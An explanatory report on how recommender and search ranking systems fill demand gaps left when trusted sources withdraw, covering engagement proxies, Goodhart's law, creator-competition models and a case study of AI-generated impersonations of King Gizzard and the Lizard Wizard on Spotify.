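# What recommender systems and search engines show when trusted sources leave: synthetic substitutes and how to prevent them

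## How ranking systems work and what a demand gap is

Suppose a listener searches a music streaming service for a band that took its albums off the service last month. The service could show an empty page, a notice that the band has left, songs by similar bands, a stranger's upload of one of the missing albums, or a track that someone made with a music generator and published under the band's name. What the listener gets depends on a ranking system, which is software that scores the available items and selects which ones to show a person in a feed, a playlist, a page of search results or an AI-written answer.

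Ranking systems exist because nobody can look through everything on a large platform. Most of the engineering goes into finding the right item among millions of wrong ones, on the assumption that the platform has the right one. That assumption fails after a withdrawal, which is the removal of a source from the system by its own choice or the platform's, but people keep looking for what the source provided.

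### From a catalogue to a few slots

Companies keep most details of their ranking private, but the broad design is public and varies little. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it using company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. A platform starts with everything it could show. Moderation filters remove items in forbidden categories. A fast, rough algorithm then picks the candidate set, perhaps 500 items that might interest the user. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. A last pass adjusts the order, for instance so that one singer doesn't fill the whole screen, and the platform shows the top few items.

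*UniRec* (2026), a paper on ranking methods, uses logs from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, where six stages narrow the candidates from 8,000 to 3,000, then 500, 100, 10 and finally 6. An original that has left the catalogue is excluded before the first of these cuts.

Ranking systems take engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, plays, watch time, likes and shares, into account at the scoring step. The Disney+ homepage is a fairly simple example. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses a person's viewing history to predict whether they will engage with each candidate title and for how long.

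The social network X predicts a good deal more. It released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. In the notes to that code, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that a model predicts for every post, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering on the post and blocking its author. The system combines them in a weighted sum:

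score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i, and wᵢ is the weight X gives to that action. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. It ranks above a post with an 8% chance of a like and no chance of any other action, which scores 0.08.

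A sum like this is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers or users want. It rarely makes up the whole score. Thorburn and his co-authors insist that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, because platforms add other terms, such as a penalty for probable ad-farm content. Spotify tells its users that the cost of content may influence recommendations, and that labels can mark songs as priorities in return for a commission on some of the streams. So "engagement-maximising" is a simplification even for feeds, though probably a fair one.

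X designed its model to score each candidate post in isolation, so a post's predicted engagement doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. (A later step does lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.) When a source withdraws, the predictions for the remaining posts therefore don't change. A fake in eleventh place moves up to tenth because a post above it is gone. Any further rise has to come from the engagement it gets in its new position.

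### Where provenance can enter

Provenance means who made an item, and how. A ranking system could take it into account at almost any stage. A moderation filter could remove impersonators, the score could include a penalty for doubtful authorship, or a final check could hold an item back. X attaches the author's username and verification status to each post before scoring. But none of the twelve filters X lists checks whether an account belongs to the person it appears to belong to, or whether a machine made the post. They remove things such as duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, muted words, blocked authors, spam and gore. The spam filter presumably catches some fakes, but only those that also look like spam.

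The models are good at detecting resemblance. The Disney+ ranker uses a text description of each title's synopsis, genre and cast, and Khokher and colleagues were pleased that it predicted sequels for people who had watched the first film. This is harmless on Disney+ because Disney controls the catalogue. On a service where anyone can upload, an impostor also writes the description, and a good imitation resembles the original in exactly the ways such a model measures.

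Listeners' behaviour could expose AI-generated tracks only if listeners can recognise them, because a play by someone who mistakes a track for human work looks like any other play in the logs. The streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users don't think they have any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% do. The two figures come from different kinds of data, but if they described the same people, at least 31% would be mistaken.

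Deezer also shows that a platform can use provenance if it wants to. It detects and tags AI-generated tracks, and according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, it has excluded more than 42 million of them from recommendations. For search, which is what a listener uses when typing in the missing band's name, it has announced a weaker measure, an optional switch due before the end of 2026. This kind of detection also covers only how a track was made, so it flags musicians who openly publish generated music but misses an impostor who records music without AI.

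### Feeds, web search and AI search

Feeds and personalised playlists rank items mainly by predicted engagement, which they estimate from the person's history because there is no query to match. At Spotify the main input is a "taste profile" inferred from what someone searches for, plays, skips and saves.

Search inside such an app combines search with recommendation. Spotify says that if many users interact with a search result, it is likely to recommend that result to others who search for similar things. This is sensible when the catalogue is full, but once the band has left, early searchers may click on an impostor because there is little else to click on, and those clicks then count in the impostor's favour.

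Web search starts from a query and mainly tries to match it. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists these ranking factors: the meaning of the query, the relevance, quality and usability of pages, and the user's context. Links from prominent websites count as a sign of quality. Google also gives some weight to provenance, and its guide to ranking systems describes software that places original reporting ahead of pages that merely cite it.

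Clicks still matter in web search. According to the court opinion in the US case against Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, the company trains Navboost, a system that learns from user behaviour, on 13 months of queries and clicks. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes search engines in general as estimating which result will most likely "yield a positive interaction". Unlike a feed, Google's search engine uses clicks as evidence of whether a page suits a query, alongside much other evidence, so calling web search engagement-optimising without qualification would be misleading.

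In AI search, a language model searches the web and writes an answer, usually with links to sources. Google says its version extends ordinary search: the model turns the question into several related queries, the core ranking systems fetch pages from the index, and the model writes the answer from those pages. A setting in Google's tool for website owners controls inclusion in these features, and a page outside the index can't appear in them.

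Other companies' retrieval works differently. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, then reran the questions to see what each engine had retrieved. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had found. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, and properties of the pages explained 2.8%. But in the larger of their two collections, gathered over US home internet connections, 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page. The model names brands it learned about in training. An AI answer could therefore still mention a newspaper whose articles the engine can no longer fetch, whereas a feed can show only actual items.

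### Kinds of demand gap

A demand gap is a topic or named source that people still look for even though little or no genuine material on it is available. Gaps arise in several ways, and how a gap arises affects what could fill it and what anyone can find out about it later.

When a band or newspaper leaves, its genuine work still exists elsewhere, and the departure date divides the data into before and after. The same is true when the platform removes the work, except that the platform then has a list of what it removed and could easily tell people. When a studio has announced a film but not yet advertised it, people search for a trailer that doesn't exist anywhere, so fakes have no original to compete with. Finally, nobody has written anything reliable on some subjects. Golebiewski and boyd call this a data void in web search, and strictly speaking it involves no withdrawal.

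Coverage of a topic can also be scarce because newsrooms are focused on other topics. *Measuring the Gap Between Media Coverage and Public Information Demand* (2026) compares news coverage with Google searches from inside Lebanon during that year's conflict. Across four categories, the conflict took up 94.9% of coverage and 36.9% of searches. Although no source had left, the economy got only 0.4% of coverage, compared with 24.6% of searches.

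It also matters whether people want a particular source or just something on a subject. In *A taxonomy of web search*, Broder distinguishes "navigational" queries, which aim at one site the user has in mind and usually have a single right result, from "informational" queries, which can have many. His example of a navigational query is the name of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. He thought a list of Israeli newspapers might be an acceptable result, but less desirable than the paper's own site. In his 2001 survey of people using the search engine AltaVista, about a quarter of queries were navigational.

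When a source leaves, people looking for it by name no longer have a right answer to find. Someone who wanted loud guitar music for a run loses very little. These two kinds of demand are hard to tell apart in practice, since a person who types a newspaper's name may just want today's news, and Broder warned that nobody can infer intent from a query with any certainty.

### What fills the gap, and how to test for it

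A genuine alternative is an authentic item from another source that could meet the same demand, such as another band's album or another newspaper's report. A copy is the original content made available elsewhere, such as a screenshot of an article or an unauthorised upload of a song. A copy may infringe copyright, but someone who reads the screenshot still gets roughly what the newspaper wrote. A synthetic substitute is a machine-generated item that takes the place of the absent original.

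People tend to confuse two properties in that last category, being made by a machine and passing for somebody else's work. Either can occur without the other, as in a generated article with an honest byline or a fake trailer edited by hand. An honestly labelled machine-made item might fully satisfy topic demand, but it can't satisfy named-source demand, however good it is. Strictly, neither can the other band's album, although it doesn't deceive anyone.

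Each case therefore raises two questions. After a withdrawal, does exposure, meaning how often people see or play an item, go more to fakes than to genuine alternatives? If so, does the ranking system cause this? The presence of a fake on a platform is not enough to answer either question.

The causal half is harder to establish, because fakes can multiply in a gap without help from ranking. *Assessing disinformation through the dynamics of supply and demand* (Gravino, Prevedello and colleagues, 2021) measured how far Italian coronavirus news diverged each day from what Italians were searching for about the virus, between December 2019 and August 2020. The share of coronavirus news that was fake tended to rise with the divergence (a correlation of 0.58). The data cover what outlets published and what people searched for, but not what any feed displayed. The most likely explanation is that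 producers of fake news respond to unmet demand faster than newspapers do, which would fill the candidate set with fakes before a ranking system had scored anything.

A fair test therefore compares the fakes' share of the candidates with their share of the exposure. If fakes make up 30% of the candidates after a withdrawal and get 30% of the exposure, the ranking has not favoured them. If they get 60%, the ranking may have favoured them, or people may have picked them out of a neutral list. To tell which, one would have to show comparable users the same candidates in another order, such as newest first.

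Platforms could run this experiment with their own logs. Outsiders seldom see a candidate set and usually have to rely on weaker evidence. For example, if a fake band appears in a personalised playlist, outsiders can tell that the ranking system served it to someone, but not how many other listeners got a real band instead.

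## What maximising engagement implies when the best item is gone

In this example, a listener searches for a band that has left the service, and the service has one slot to fill. The system picks the candidate with the highest predicted engagement, e, which here is the probability that the listener plays it. Each option also has a value, v, which is what the listener would gain or lose by getting it if they knew who made it and how. An empty page has a value of zero. The numbers are illustrative.

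| Option | e | v |
|---|---|---|
| The band's own album | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| A synthetic substitute under the band's name | 0.30 | −0.2 |
| Another real band | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

While the album is available, it has the highest predicted engagement and the highest value to the listener. Once it is gone, the system shows the synthetic substitute, which has the highest remaining predicted engagement, at 0.30. Engagement halves, and value falls from 0.8 to −0.2, so the listener would be better off with an empty page. The other band is worth 0.4 to the listener, but the system doesn't show it because its predicted engagement is 0.05 lower than the substitute's. If its predicted engagement were 0.35, the system would show it, and the listener would lose 0.4 from the withdrawal instead of 1.0.

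So withdrawal alone is not enough. A withdrawal puts a fake in the slot only if

best genuine alternative's e < best fake's e < original's e

If the first inequality fails, a real band gets the slot. If the second fails, the fake already had the slot, so the withdrawal changes nothing. The system never shows an empty page, because any item that might be played has higher expected engagement than no item.

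The condition is easier to meet for named-source demand than for topic demand, because a track with the missing band's name on it looks like a better match than a track by another band. Someone who just wanted loud guitar music has dozens of real bands to choose from, and the best of them will probably beat an imitation of the missing one. Anything that raises the scores of machine-made items, such as a ranking model that favours machine-written text, would make the condition easier to meet.

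The fake's row also depends on listeners mistaking the track for a real one. Its v is for a listener who knows where the track came from, while its e comes from the behaviour of listeners who may not know. If they all recognised the fake, its e might well drop below 0.25. A listener who knowingly enjoys an AI imitation has a positive v, so nothing has gone wrong for that person.

Real result pages have more than one slot. With two, the page would show the album and the fake before the withdrawal, and the fake and the other band afterwards. Extra slots help people who can tell the items apart. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) cites a proof that when a system shows each user K items, the welfare that users lose through competition between creators is at most on the order of 1/log K. But a listener who thinks the fake is real will play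 it however many real bands are listed below it.

### Goodhart's law

Even before the band left, the system ranked the fake above the other band, although the other band had more value. This did no harm because the system showed only the top item, and the band that later left ranked first by both engagement and value. An engineer who compared the two measures on the results people received would have found that they matched well, because almost all of those results were originals.

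This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. If the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, then choosing the items with the highest scores also selects for noise, and every imperfect measure has this problem. Predicted plays reflect things other than what a track is worth to the listener, such as a familiar name, and a fake gets most of its score from those.

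The extremal variant comes closer to describing a withdrawal. In this variant, the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but relates to it differently elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime and give the example of wind speed and height, whose relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A system that learned what plays mean while originals were present is in a similar position once the originals are gone. The variant fits only loosely, because in Manheim and Garrabrant's account, selection for high scores pushes the system into unfamiliar conditions. After a withdrawal, the system optimises as hard as before, and the winning score falls because somebody has removed an item from the candidate set.

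*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal failures often come with little or no warning. In the example, the platform would see its play rate for the band's name fall from 60% to 30% and might well look for a fix. But if it tested the other band in the slot, the rate would drop further, to 25%, so the fake would be the better fix by the platform's own measure.

The causal variant covers interventions that change the metric without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores. A service that began playing the top result automatically would increase its play count in this way, whether or not any sources had withdrawn.

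In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the metric. The standard story is that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras. Payment per play is a reward of this kind. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the breeder changes something that affects the metric but that the authority had ignored because it had never varied. While only the band released music under its own name, every track with that name came from the band. A faker exploits this by putting the name on other tracks.

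How bad the result is depends on how far the metric can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often very large discrepancies arise between the metric and the goal. Their theorems concern ever harder optimisation and don't cover a shrinking candidate set, but a result worth −0.2 is clearly harmful.

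### When a fake is worth making

So far the fake has simply been there, waiting in second place. Somebody has to make it, and a faker who is in it for the money will do so when

requests × share won × payment per play > cost of making the fake

The share won is the fraction of requests that end in a play of the fake. Suppose people ask for the band 100,000 times and the service pays $0.004 per play. While the album is available, perhaps 1% of requests end with someone scrolling past the album and playing the fake, which earns $4. After the album is withdrawn, the fake is in the slot every time and 30% of people play it, as in the table, which earns $120.

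If a convincing fake costs $50 to make, the faker would lose $46 before the band withdraws and make a $70 profit afterwards, so the fake appears only once the band has left. If the fake costs $2, the faker profits in both cases, so it appears whether or not the band leaves.

Cheap generation therefore changes when the first imitation appears. If a fake costs $50 to make, it appears some time after the band leaves, and another real band could become the usual result in the meantime. A $2 fake is already in the candidate set on the day the band leaves.

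Cheaper fakes also make many more obscure bands worth imitating. At a 30% share, a $50 fake needs about 41,700 requests to break even, while a $2 fake needs about 1,700. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) applies the same economics to AI content in general: people would happily consume a wide range of highly specialised material, but most of it has too small an audience to justify the cost of making it. The same arithmetic applies to honest generated music.

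Low cost also lets more fakers compete. If they split the $120 equally, two can make a profit when a fake costs $50 to make, and 59 can when it costs $2. The ranking system picks the highest-scoring fake, and the best of 59 will usually score higher than the best of two. Cheap generation therefore raises the best fake's e, the middle term of the substitution condition.

In music, supply already looks more like the $2 case. *Dream machine* (2026) cites reports that Deezer was receiving 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44% of all new uploads, up from 50,000 a day the previous November. These figures include all AI-generated tracks, most of which may not imitate any particular artist, but they suggest that uploaders aren't waiting for real artists to leave.

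The calculation keeps the number of requests fixed, which is doubtful. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) cites work by Qian and Xie on the streaming platform Twitch, where a star's exit reduced viewing and production in closely related categories. If requests for the band fell from 100,000 to 40,000, the fake would earn $48. The faker with costs of $50 would stay out, but the one with costs of $2 would still make $46. Qian and Xie also found that smaller creators of similar material put in less effort after the star left, which helps the fakers by weakening the genuine alternatives.

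### What formal models of creator competition add

Economists and computer scientists have built many models of creators who compete for exposure in a ranking system. In most, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no creator would gain by changing only their own. Very few models include a popular creator who leaves for their own reasons, so the implications for withdrawal often have to be derived from the equations.

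*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) comes closest to the entry calculation. Each creator in the model chooses a quality q between 0 and 1, defined as the probability that a user who sees the item engages with it. In one version, creators split a fixed reward in proportion to q. Entry then depends on how cheaply a newcomer can make a barely passable item. The newcomer stays out if its marginal cost at q = 0 exceeds 1 divided by the incumbents' total quality. In the paper's example, two incumbents with costs of ½q² each settle at q = ½, so the barrier is 1. A third creator with costs of ½q² + 4q stays out because its marginal cost at q = 0 is 4.

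The paper doesn't cover the removal of an incumbent, but it is easy to solve the same equations for the remaining incumbent and the third creator. The third creator now enters, with a quality of about 0.012, and collects about 5% of the reward. The remaining incumbent, with no serious rival left, cuts its quality from 0.5 to about 0.22. If the third creator's starting cost had been below 1 instead of 4, it would have entered with both incumbents still in place. This resembles the example of the $50 fake and the $2 fake, but it also shows that a withdrawal can make the surviving genuine work worse. The third creator, however, only produces poor work and doesn't impersonate anyone.

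Zhu and colleagues also study rewards that depend on rank, and prove that under certain conditions incumbents leave no profit for a newcomer. One condition is that the newcomer has the same costs as everyone else, which fails if the newcomer can generate content more cheaply.

How much exposure a withdrawal hands to a fake depends on how sharply the system favours its top item. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, give each item i a score sᵢ for how well it matches a user, and set its probability of exposure at

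pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how evenly exposure spreads. They hold the ranking system and the demand fixed, and leave out production costs and users' welfare. Their main finding is about competition in general: when the system spreads exposure widely in order to explore, creators make broadly appealing items, and when it explores little they specialise.

Under this formula, deleting one item multiplies every other item's exposure by the same factor. If the original had 60% of exposure, the fake 22% and the other band 18%, deleting the original would raise the last two to 55% and 45%. The fake gains a lot of listeners, but the ratio of its exposure to the other band's stays the same, at least until new clicks change the scores. As τ approaches zero, the top item gets all the exposure, which is the case in the table.

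### Whether a withdrawal also weakens the fakes

Generators learn from human work, so a departure may reduce their output too, but their share of the content can still rise. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models the AI's output on a topic as αs^β, where s is the total amount of human content on that topic, weighted by quality, α measures how efficiently the AI uses data, and β lies between 0 and 1. If α = 1, β = 0.5 and human content falls from 100 to 81, the AI's output falls from 10 to 9, but its share of the total rises from 9.1% to 10% because it shrinks proportionally less than the human content. A generator trained before the withdrawal keeps what it has learned, so in practice its output may not fall at all.

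That sum assumes that the other human creators carry on as before. Yao and colleagues prove that, in competition on a single topic, existing creators make less in total when a newcomer joins. This implies that those who remain should make more when someone leaves. The Twitch evidence suggests the opposite, perhaps because a star draws an audience that smaller creators depend on.

*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) suggests that a shortage of human work could make AI output worse until audiences want human work again. This seems plausible for creators as a whole over a long period, but one band's departure would barely affect AI output.

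The other results from Yao and colleagues are about competition in general. Humans and AI can coexist in a stable equilibrium. When everyone can use AI for free, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch to it, and if creators multiply much faster than the audience, nearly all of them do. Their introduction does mention that Universal Music Group pulled its songs from TikTok in 2024 and complained of a flood of AI-generated recordings there, but the AI tracks had arrived before the label left.

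*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that has two creators and also sells its own AI content. The platform earns more when both creators stay and the AI sells than when one creator leaves, so it sells as much AI content as it can without driving either out.

### Whether fakers can aim at the gap

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) assumes a platform that can't tell AI content from human work. Each creator either makes an item to their own taste, at a cost, or takes a random one from a generator for free. An item's revenue is proportional to (demand/supply)^α in its niche. With α = 0.5, if a withdrawal halves the supply in a niche, each remaining item there earns 41% more.

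The generator never reproduces people's tastes exactly, so it makes too much content for some niches and too little for others. If it comes close enough, the only equilibrium without extra payments is one in which every creator uses AI. In a simple case where the market has two equal halves, human creators remain without extra payments only if less than about 14% of the generator's output goes to the half it underserves.

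In this model, nobody can steer the generator, so free content can't be aimed at a gap, and the extra 41% in revenue would attract people who make things by hand. Chaimanowong defends the assumption for variations on a single prompt, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, where further customisation takes effort. But someone who asks a music generator for a particular band's style is steering it with almost no effort. When steering is that easy, the higher revenue would presumably attract fakers first. Who fills the gap therefore depends largely on how well cheap tools can imitate a named source.

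### Models in which nobody leaves in protest

Some models do let creators leave. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) surveys a group of them in which creators quit because the ranking system gives them too little exposure, so those who leave are the ones few people were seeing. By contrast, a band that leaves in protest may be the top result for its name, and more exposure wouldn't have kept it.

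Other models, such as *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), keep the set of creators fixed. In that model, the platform shows each user the best-matching item, and production costs rise with quality raised to a power β. When costs rise steeply enough, producers specialise. For two users with entirely different tastes, this happens once β exceeds 2. Specialists can make a profit, whereas producers who all make the same kind of thing earn none. This bears on withdrawal only indirectly, but it suggests that in a market of specialists, the nearest real alternative to a departed band may be a poor match, which a fake could easily outrank.

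Cheap AI generation can also do harm when all the originals are still available. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), AI content makes good work harder to find, and once that effect is strong enough, cheaper AI production lowers total welfare even though prices fall.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators respond when a recommender maximises engagement. Creators can raise engagement through quality, which users like, or through tricks, which users dislike. Suppose that tricks take no effort, all users are alike, and even an item made without effort has some value to them. Creators then add tricks until the item is worth nothing to users. If the system recommends items at random instead, creators have no reason to add tricks, so users are better off. When users differ in how much trickery they tolerate, ranking by engagement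 can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator targets a narrow group and invests little.

These are strong results against maximising engagement, but they concern tricks that users notice and put up with. They don't cover the fake band in the table, which depends on listeners not noticing that it's fake. Immorlica and colleagues assume that users can see what an item is worth to them and skip anything worth less than zero, and that the platform never recommends such an item. Under those assumptions, a substitute worth −0.2 would not be recommended, and the other band would get the slot. They acknowledge in a footnote that real users can't always judge an item before consuming it.

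A recommendation can also have negative value without deception. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, find that the most profitable algorithm for an advertising-funded platform recommends some items that leave viewers worse off, even when everyone is fully informed. The platform does this because exposure encourages creators to produce, and more content draws a larger audience.

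## Spotify and the imitation of King Gizzard and the Lizard Wizard

In July 2025 the Australian rock band King Gizzard and the Lizard Wizard took its music off Spotify in protest against Daniel Ek, then the company's chief executive, who had led a €600 million investment in Helsing, a German maker of military drones and AI tools for weapons. The band removed all 27 albums, according to The Music's *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard, Spotify Respond To AI Impersonator*. Its official profile stayed up with a single track, a remix the band had made for another act, Confidence Man. The albums were still on Bandcamp, where listeners could name their own price.

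The King Gizzard case matches the example of the missing band about as closely as a real case could. Listeners wanted a specific band, the date it left Spotify is known, and fakes appeared twice.

### Two impersonators

Platformer's *Spotify's doppelgänger problem* reported the first imitation in November 2025. Fans noticed that four songs from King Gizzard's 2025 album *Phantom Island* still played, but as bland instrumental covers. Spotify displayed them with the band's name, song titles and artwork, and they also played from the album's page. A fan who tapped "view album" landed on a page for the apparent maker, an act called Jayilor. The four tracks together had more than 10 million streams. Spotify removed them after Platformer asked about them. It said the fakes weren't "immediately caught through the usual checks" because the band had taken down its catalogue.

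Platformer doesn't say that Jayilor used AI. Tangermann added that detail a month later in *King Gizzard Responds to Being Impersonated by AI on Spotify*, which cites Platformer's story. Jayilor may have been a person who made the music without AI.

The second impersonator was an account called King Lizard Wizard. A listener complained on Reddit that their Release Radar, a personalized weekly Spotify playlist of new music, included a "bad AI ripoff" of the band. In December, Tangermann reported in *King Gizzard Pulled Their Music From Spotify in Protest* that every song on the account had the title and lyrics of a real King Gizzard song, and that some credited the band's singer, Stu Mackenzie, as composer and lyricist. Tangermann suspected that someone had fed the lyrics to a music generator and told it to copy the band's sound. A search for "King Gizzard" returned the band's own profile,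 with the fake directly below it. The top song result was the fake version of "Rattlesnake".

The account disappeared after the story ran. Spotify said it prohibits artist impersonation, and that it had removed the content and paid no royalties on the streams. Mackenzie told The Music that he was "trying to see the irony in this situation". Engadget's *An AI copycat of King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard went unnoticed* (2025) found that, after the removal, searches for either name returned only the band's own page. Spotify's search can therefore return almost nothing when no impostor is available.

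### How many listeners, and for how long

Most of the December coverage repeats Tangermann's first article, so a dozen news stories amount to one or two investigations. The stories still differ on how long the fake was online. Tangermann wrote in December that the uploads dated from "last month" and had been live for weeks. Moderelli (2025), in *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard Respond to AI Clone on Spotify*, writes that the account appeared in early December and gathered listeners "over weeks". Moderelli's two claims can't both be true, because Spotify had removed the account by 9 December.

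The claim of "months" appears without a source in Startup Daily's *When King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard quit Spotify, an AI rip-off* (2025), republished from The Conversation. It may be confused with the five months between the band's exit and the discovery of the fake. The same article puts the impostor at the top of the search results, but according to Tangermann, it topped the results for songs, not artists. "Weeks" is the best estimate, though it seems to rest on Tangermann alone.

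The audience figures are more consistent. The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for Spotify to supplant King Gizzard* gives more than 32,000 plays for the fake "Rattlesnake", one of five songs on the account. Kahn (2025), in *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard's Stu Mackenzie Reacts To Spotify AI*, gives over 34,000 monthly listeners, and Moderelli more than 35,000 listeners. The last two figures probably come from the same counter. If the figures are roughly right, the average listener played "Rattlesnake" less than once, so few people can have returned to it often. This suggests people were trying something they had come across more than it suggests a following.

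We can't tell from these numbers how people reached the fake. They could have come from playlists, search or links, and some of the plays could have been from bots. The evidence that Spotify recommended the track is a Reddit post about one listener's Release Radar. Moderelli writes that it appeared in "some listeners'" playlists, and Kahn also uses the plural, but neither identifies a second listener, so the evidence establishes only that Spotify recommended the fake at least once.

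Jayilor got less attention, although its four tracks had about 300 times as many streams as the fake "Rattlesnake" had plays. That total may include plays from Jayilor's own pages and, if Spotify carried over the counts from the originals, plays of the real songs. If those plays make up less than half of the total, the larger of the two substitutions may not have involved AI.

### How the fakes could have reached listeners

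Spotify says it orders search results by the user's listening history, current popularity and all-time popularity, and that artists with more streams and followers generally appear higher. It does not list who made a track as a factor. The fake presumably matched searches for the band because it had a similar name and identical titles. A new track with 32,000 plays would have had little chance of ranking above the band's own "Rattlesnake", which had years of plays, but after the original was removed, 32,000 plays were apparently enough for the top spot.

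This fits the condition for substitution, since the Confidence Man remix was still on the service and the fake "Rattlesnake" ranked above it. But Tangermann describes a single search, and Spotify personalises results. Playing the fake while researching the story could have raised its rank in the reporter's own results.

Release Radar works differently because it contains only new releases. "Rattlesnake" is an old song, so the band's recording wouldn't have been in the playlist even if the band had stayed. The withdrawal therefore didn't free a slot there.

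According to Spotify's *Getting music on Release Radar*, the playlist draws on artists a listener follows, artists they listen to, and other artists Spotify thinks they will like. It orders the songs by factors such as release date and how much it expects the listener to enjoy them. Each of the three sources suggests a route for the fake, and all three routes are hypotheses:

- Spotify's software could have confused the two names and treated followers of the real band as followers of the fake. The credits for Mackenzie shouldn't have caused this, since Release Radar counts only main and featured artists.
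- The listener could have played one of the fake's songs earlier, perhaps after a search. Spotify leaves out songs a listener has already heard but may include another from the same release.
- The system could have judged the fake similar to music the listener already played. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems* summarises a talk by Spotify's Mounia Lalmas, who listed user playlists, listening history and metadata from labels among the data behind recommendations. A fan who added the fake to a playlist of real King Gizzard songs would have linked the two, and an impostor can supply misleading metadata.

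Similarity to the band seems the most likely reason for the recommendation, because it requires neither a malfunction nor an earlier play. If so, the recommender was working normally on an item that somebody had built to resemble the band.

The withdrawal may also have helped the imitations get past Spotify's checks. Release Radar excludes re-releases of songs already on Spotify and some alternative versions. While the band's catalogue was up, a similar check might have caught a new track with the title and lyrics of an existing song. After the withdrawal, Spotify had no original on the service to compare it with. Spotify's explanation for failing to catch Jayilor supports this, and it is the only mechanism in the case that the company has confirmed, though it didn't say what its usual checks are.

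It is still unclear how Jayilor's covers got onto the band's album page. Spotify's developer page *Track Relinking* describes a feature that might explain it. When a track isn't available in a listener's country, the player looks for another instance of the same track, usually one released under a different licence, and plays that. If the software mistook a cover for another instance of the missing song, listeners would have heard someone else's audio under the band's name and artwork, as the fans described. This too is a guess, but if it's right, the substitution had nothing to do with ranking or engagement and came from a feature meant to keep tracks playable.

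### What the withdrawal added

Many artists who never left Spotify have also been impersonated. Blunt Magazine's *Spotify Spotted Platforming An AI-Copycat of King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard* lists AI-generated tracks that appeared on the official profiles of Anthrax, Oceansize, the fictional K-pop group Huntr/X and several dead musicians. Spotify blamed SoundOn, a distributor owned by TikTok. The music distributor iMusician, citing Music Business Worldwide, reports that Sony Music asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 AI-generated songs impersonating its artists, including Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles.

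The practice predates AI. In *Scammers Share Fake King Gizzard Songs on Spotify*, Carroll recalls a 2015 Pitchfork article about acts with vague names that released soundalike versions of hits. Jayilor did much the same. Its cover of "Jai Ho", from the film *Slumdog Millionaire*, had nearly 16 million streams, more than its four King Gizzard tracks combined.

The A.V. Club noted that the same King Lizard Wizard songs were also on YouTube. King Gizzard had boycotted Spotify but still had its official videos on YouTube, so the uploader, or someone copying the uploader, put the fakes on a service where the originals were also available. This is what the entry calculation predicts for very cheap fakes, and it suggests that the gap on Spotify was not the only reason anyone made them. Comparing plays on the two services would be more informative, because YouTube could also recommend real King Gizzard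 songs, but The A.V. Club gives no figures for YouTube.

The withdrawal probably did more to make the fakes visible than to cause them, because it removed their strongest competitor in search and the material that Spotify's checks relied on. Complete Music Update explains that a boycott generally applies to a band's recordings, while publishers and collecting societies license the songs separately. Publishers seldom block covers, so lawful covers can stay on the service after a band leaves. King Lizard Wizard was easier to remove because it put the band's lyrics to different music. That makes an adaptation, which a publisher is in a stronger position to block.

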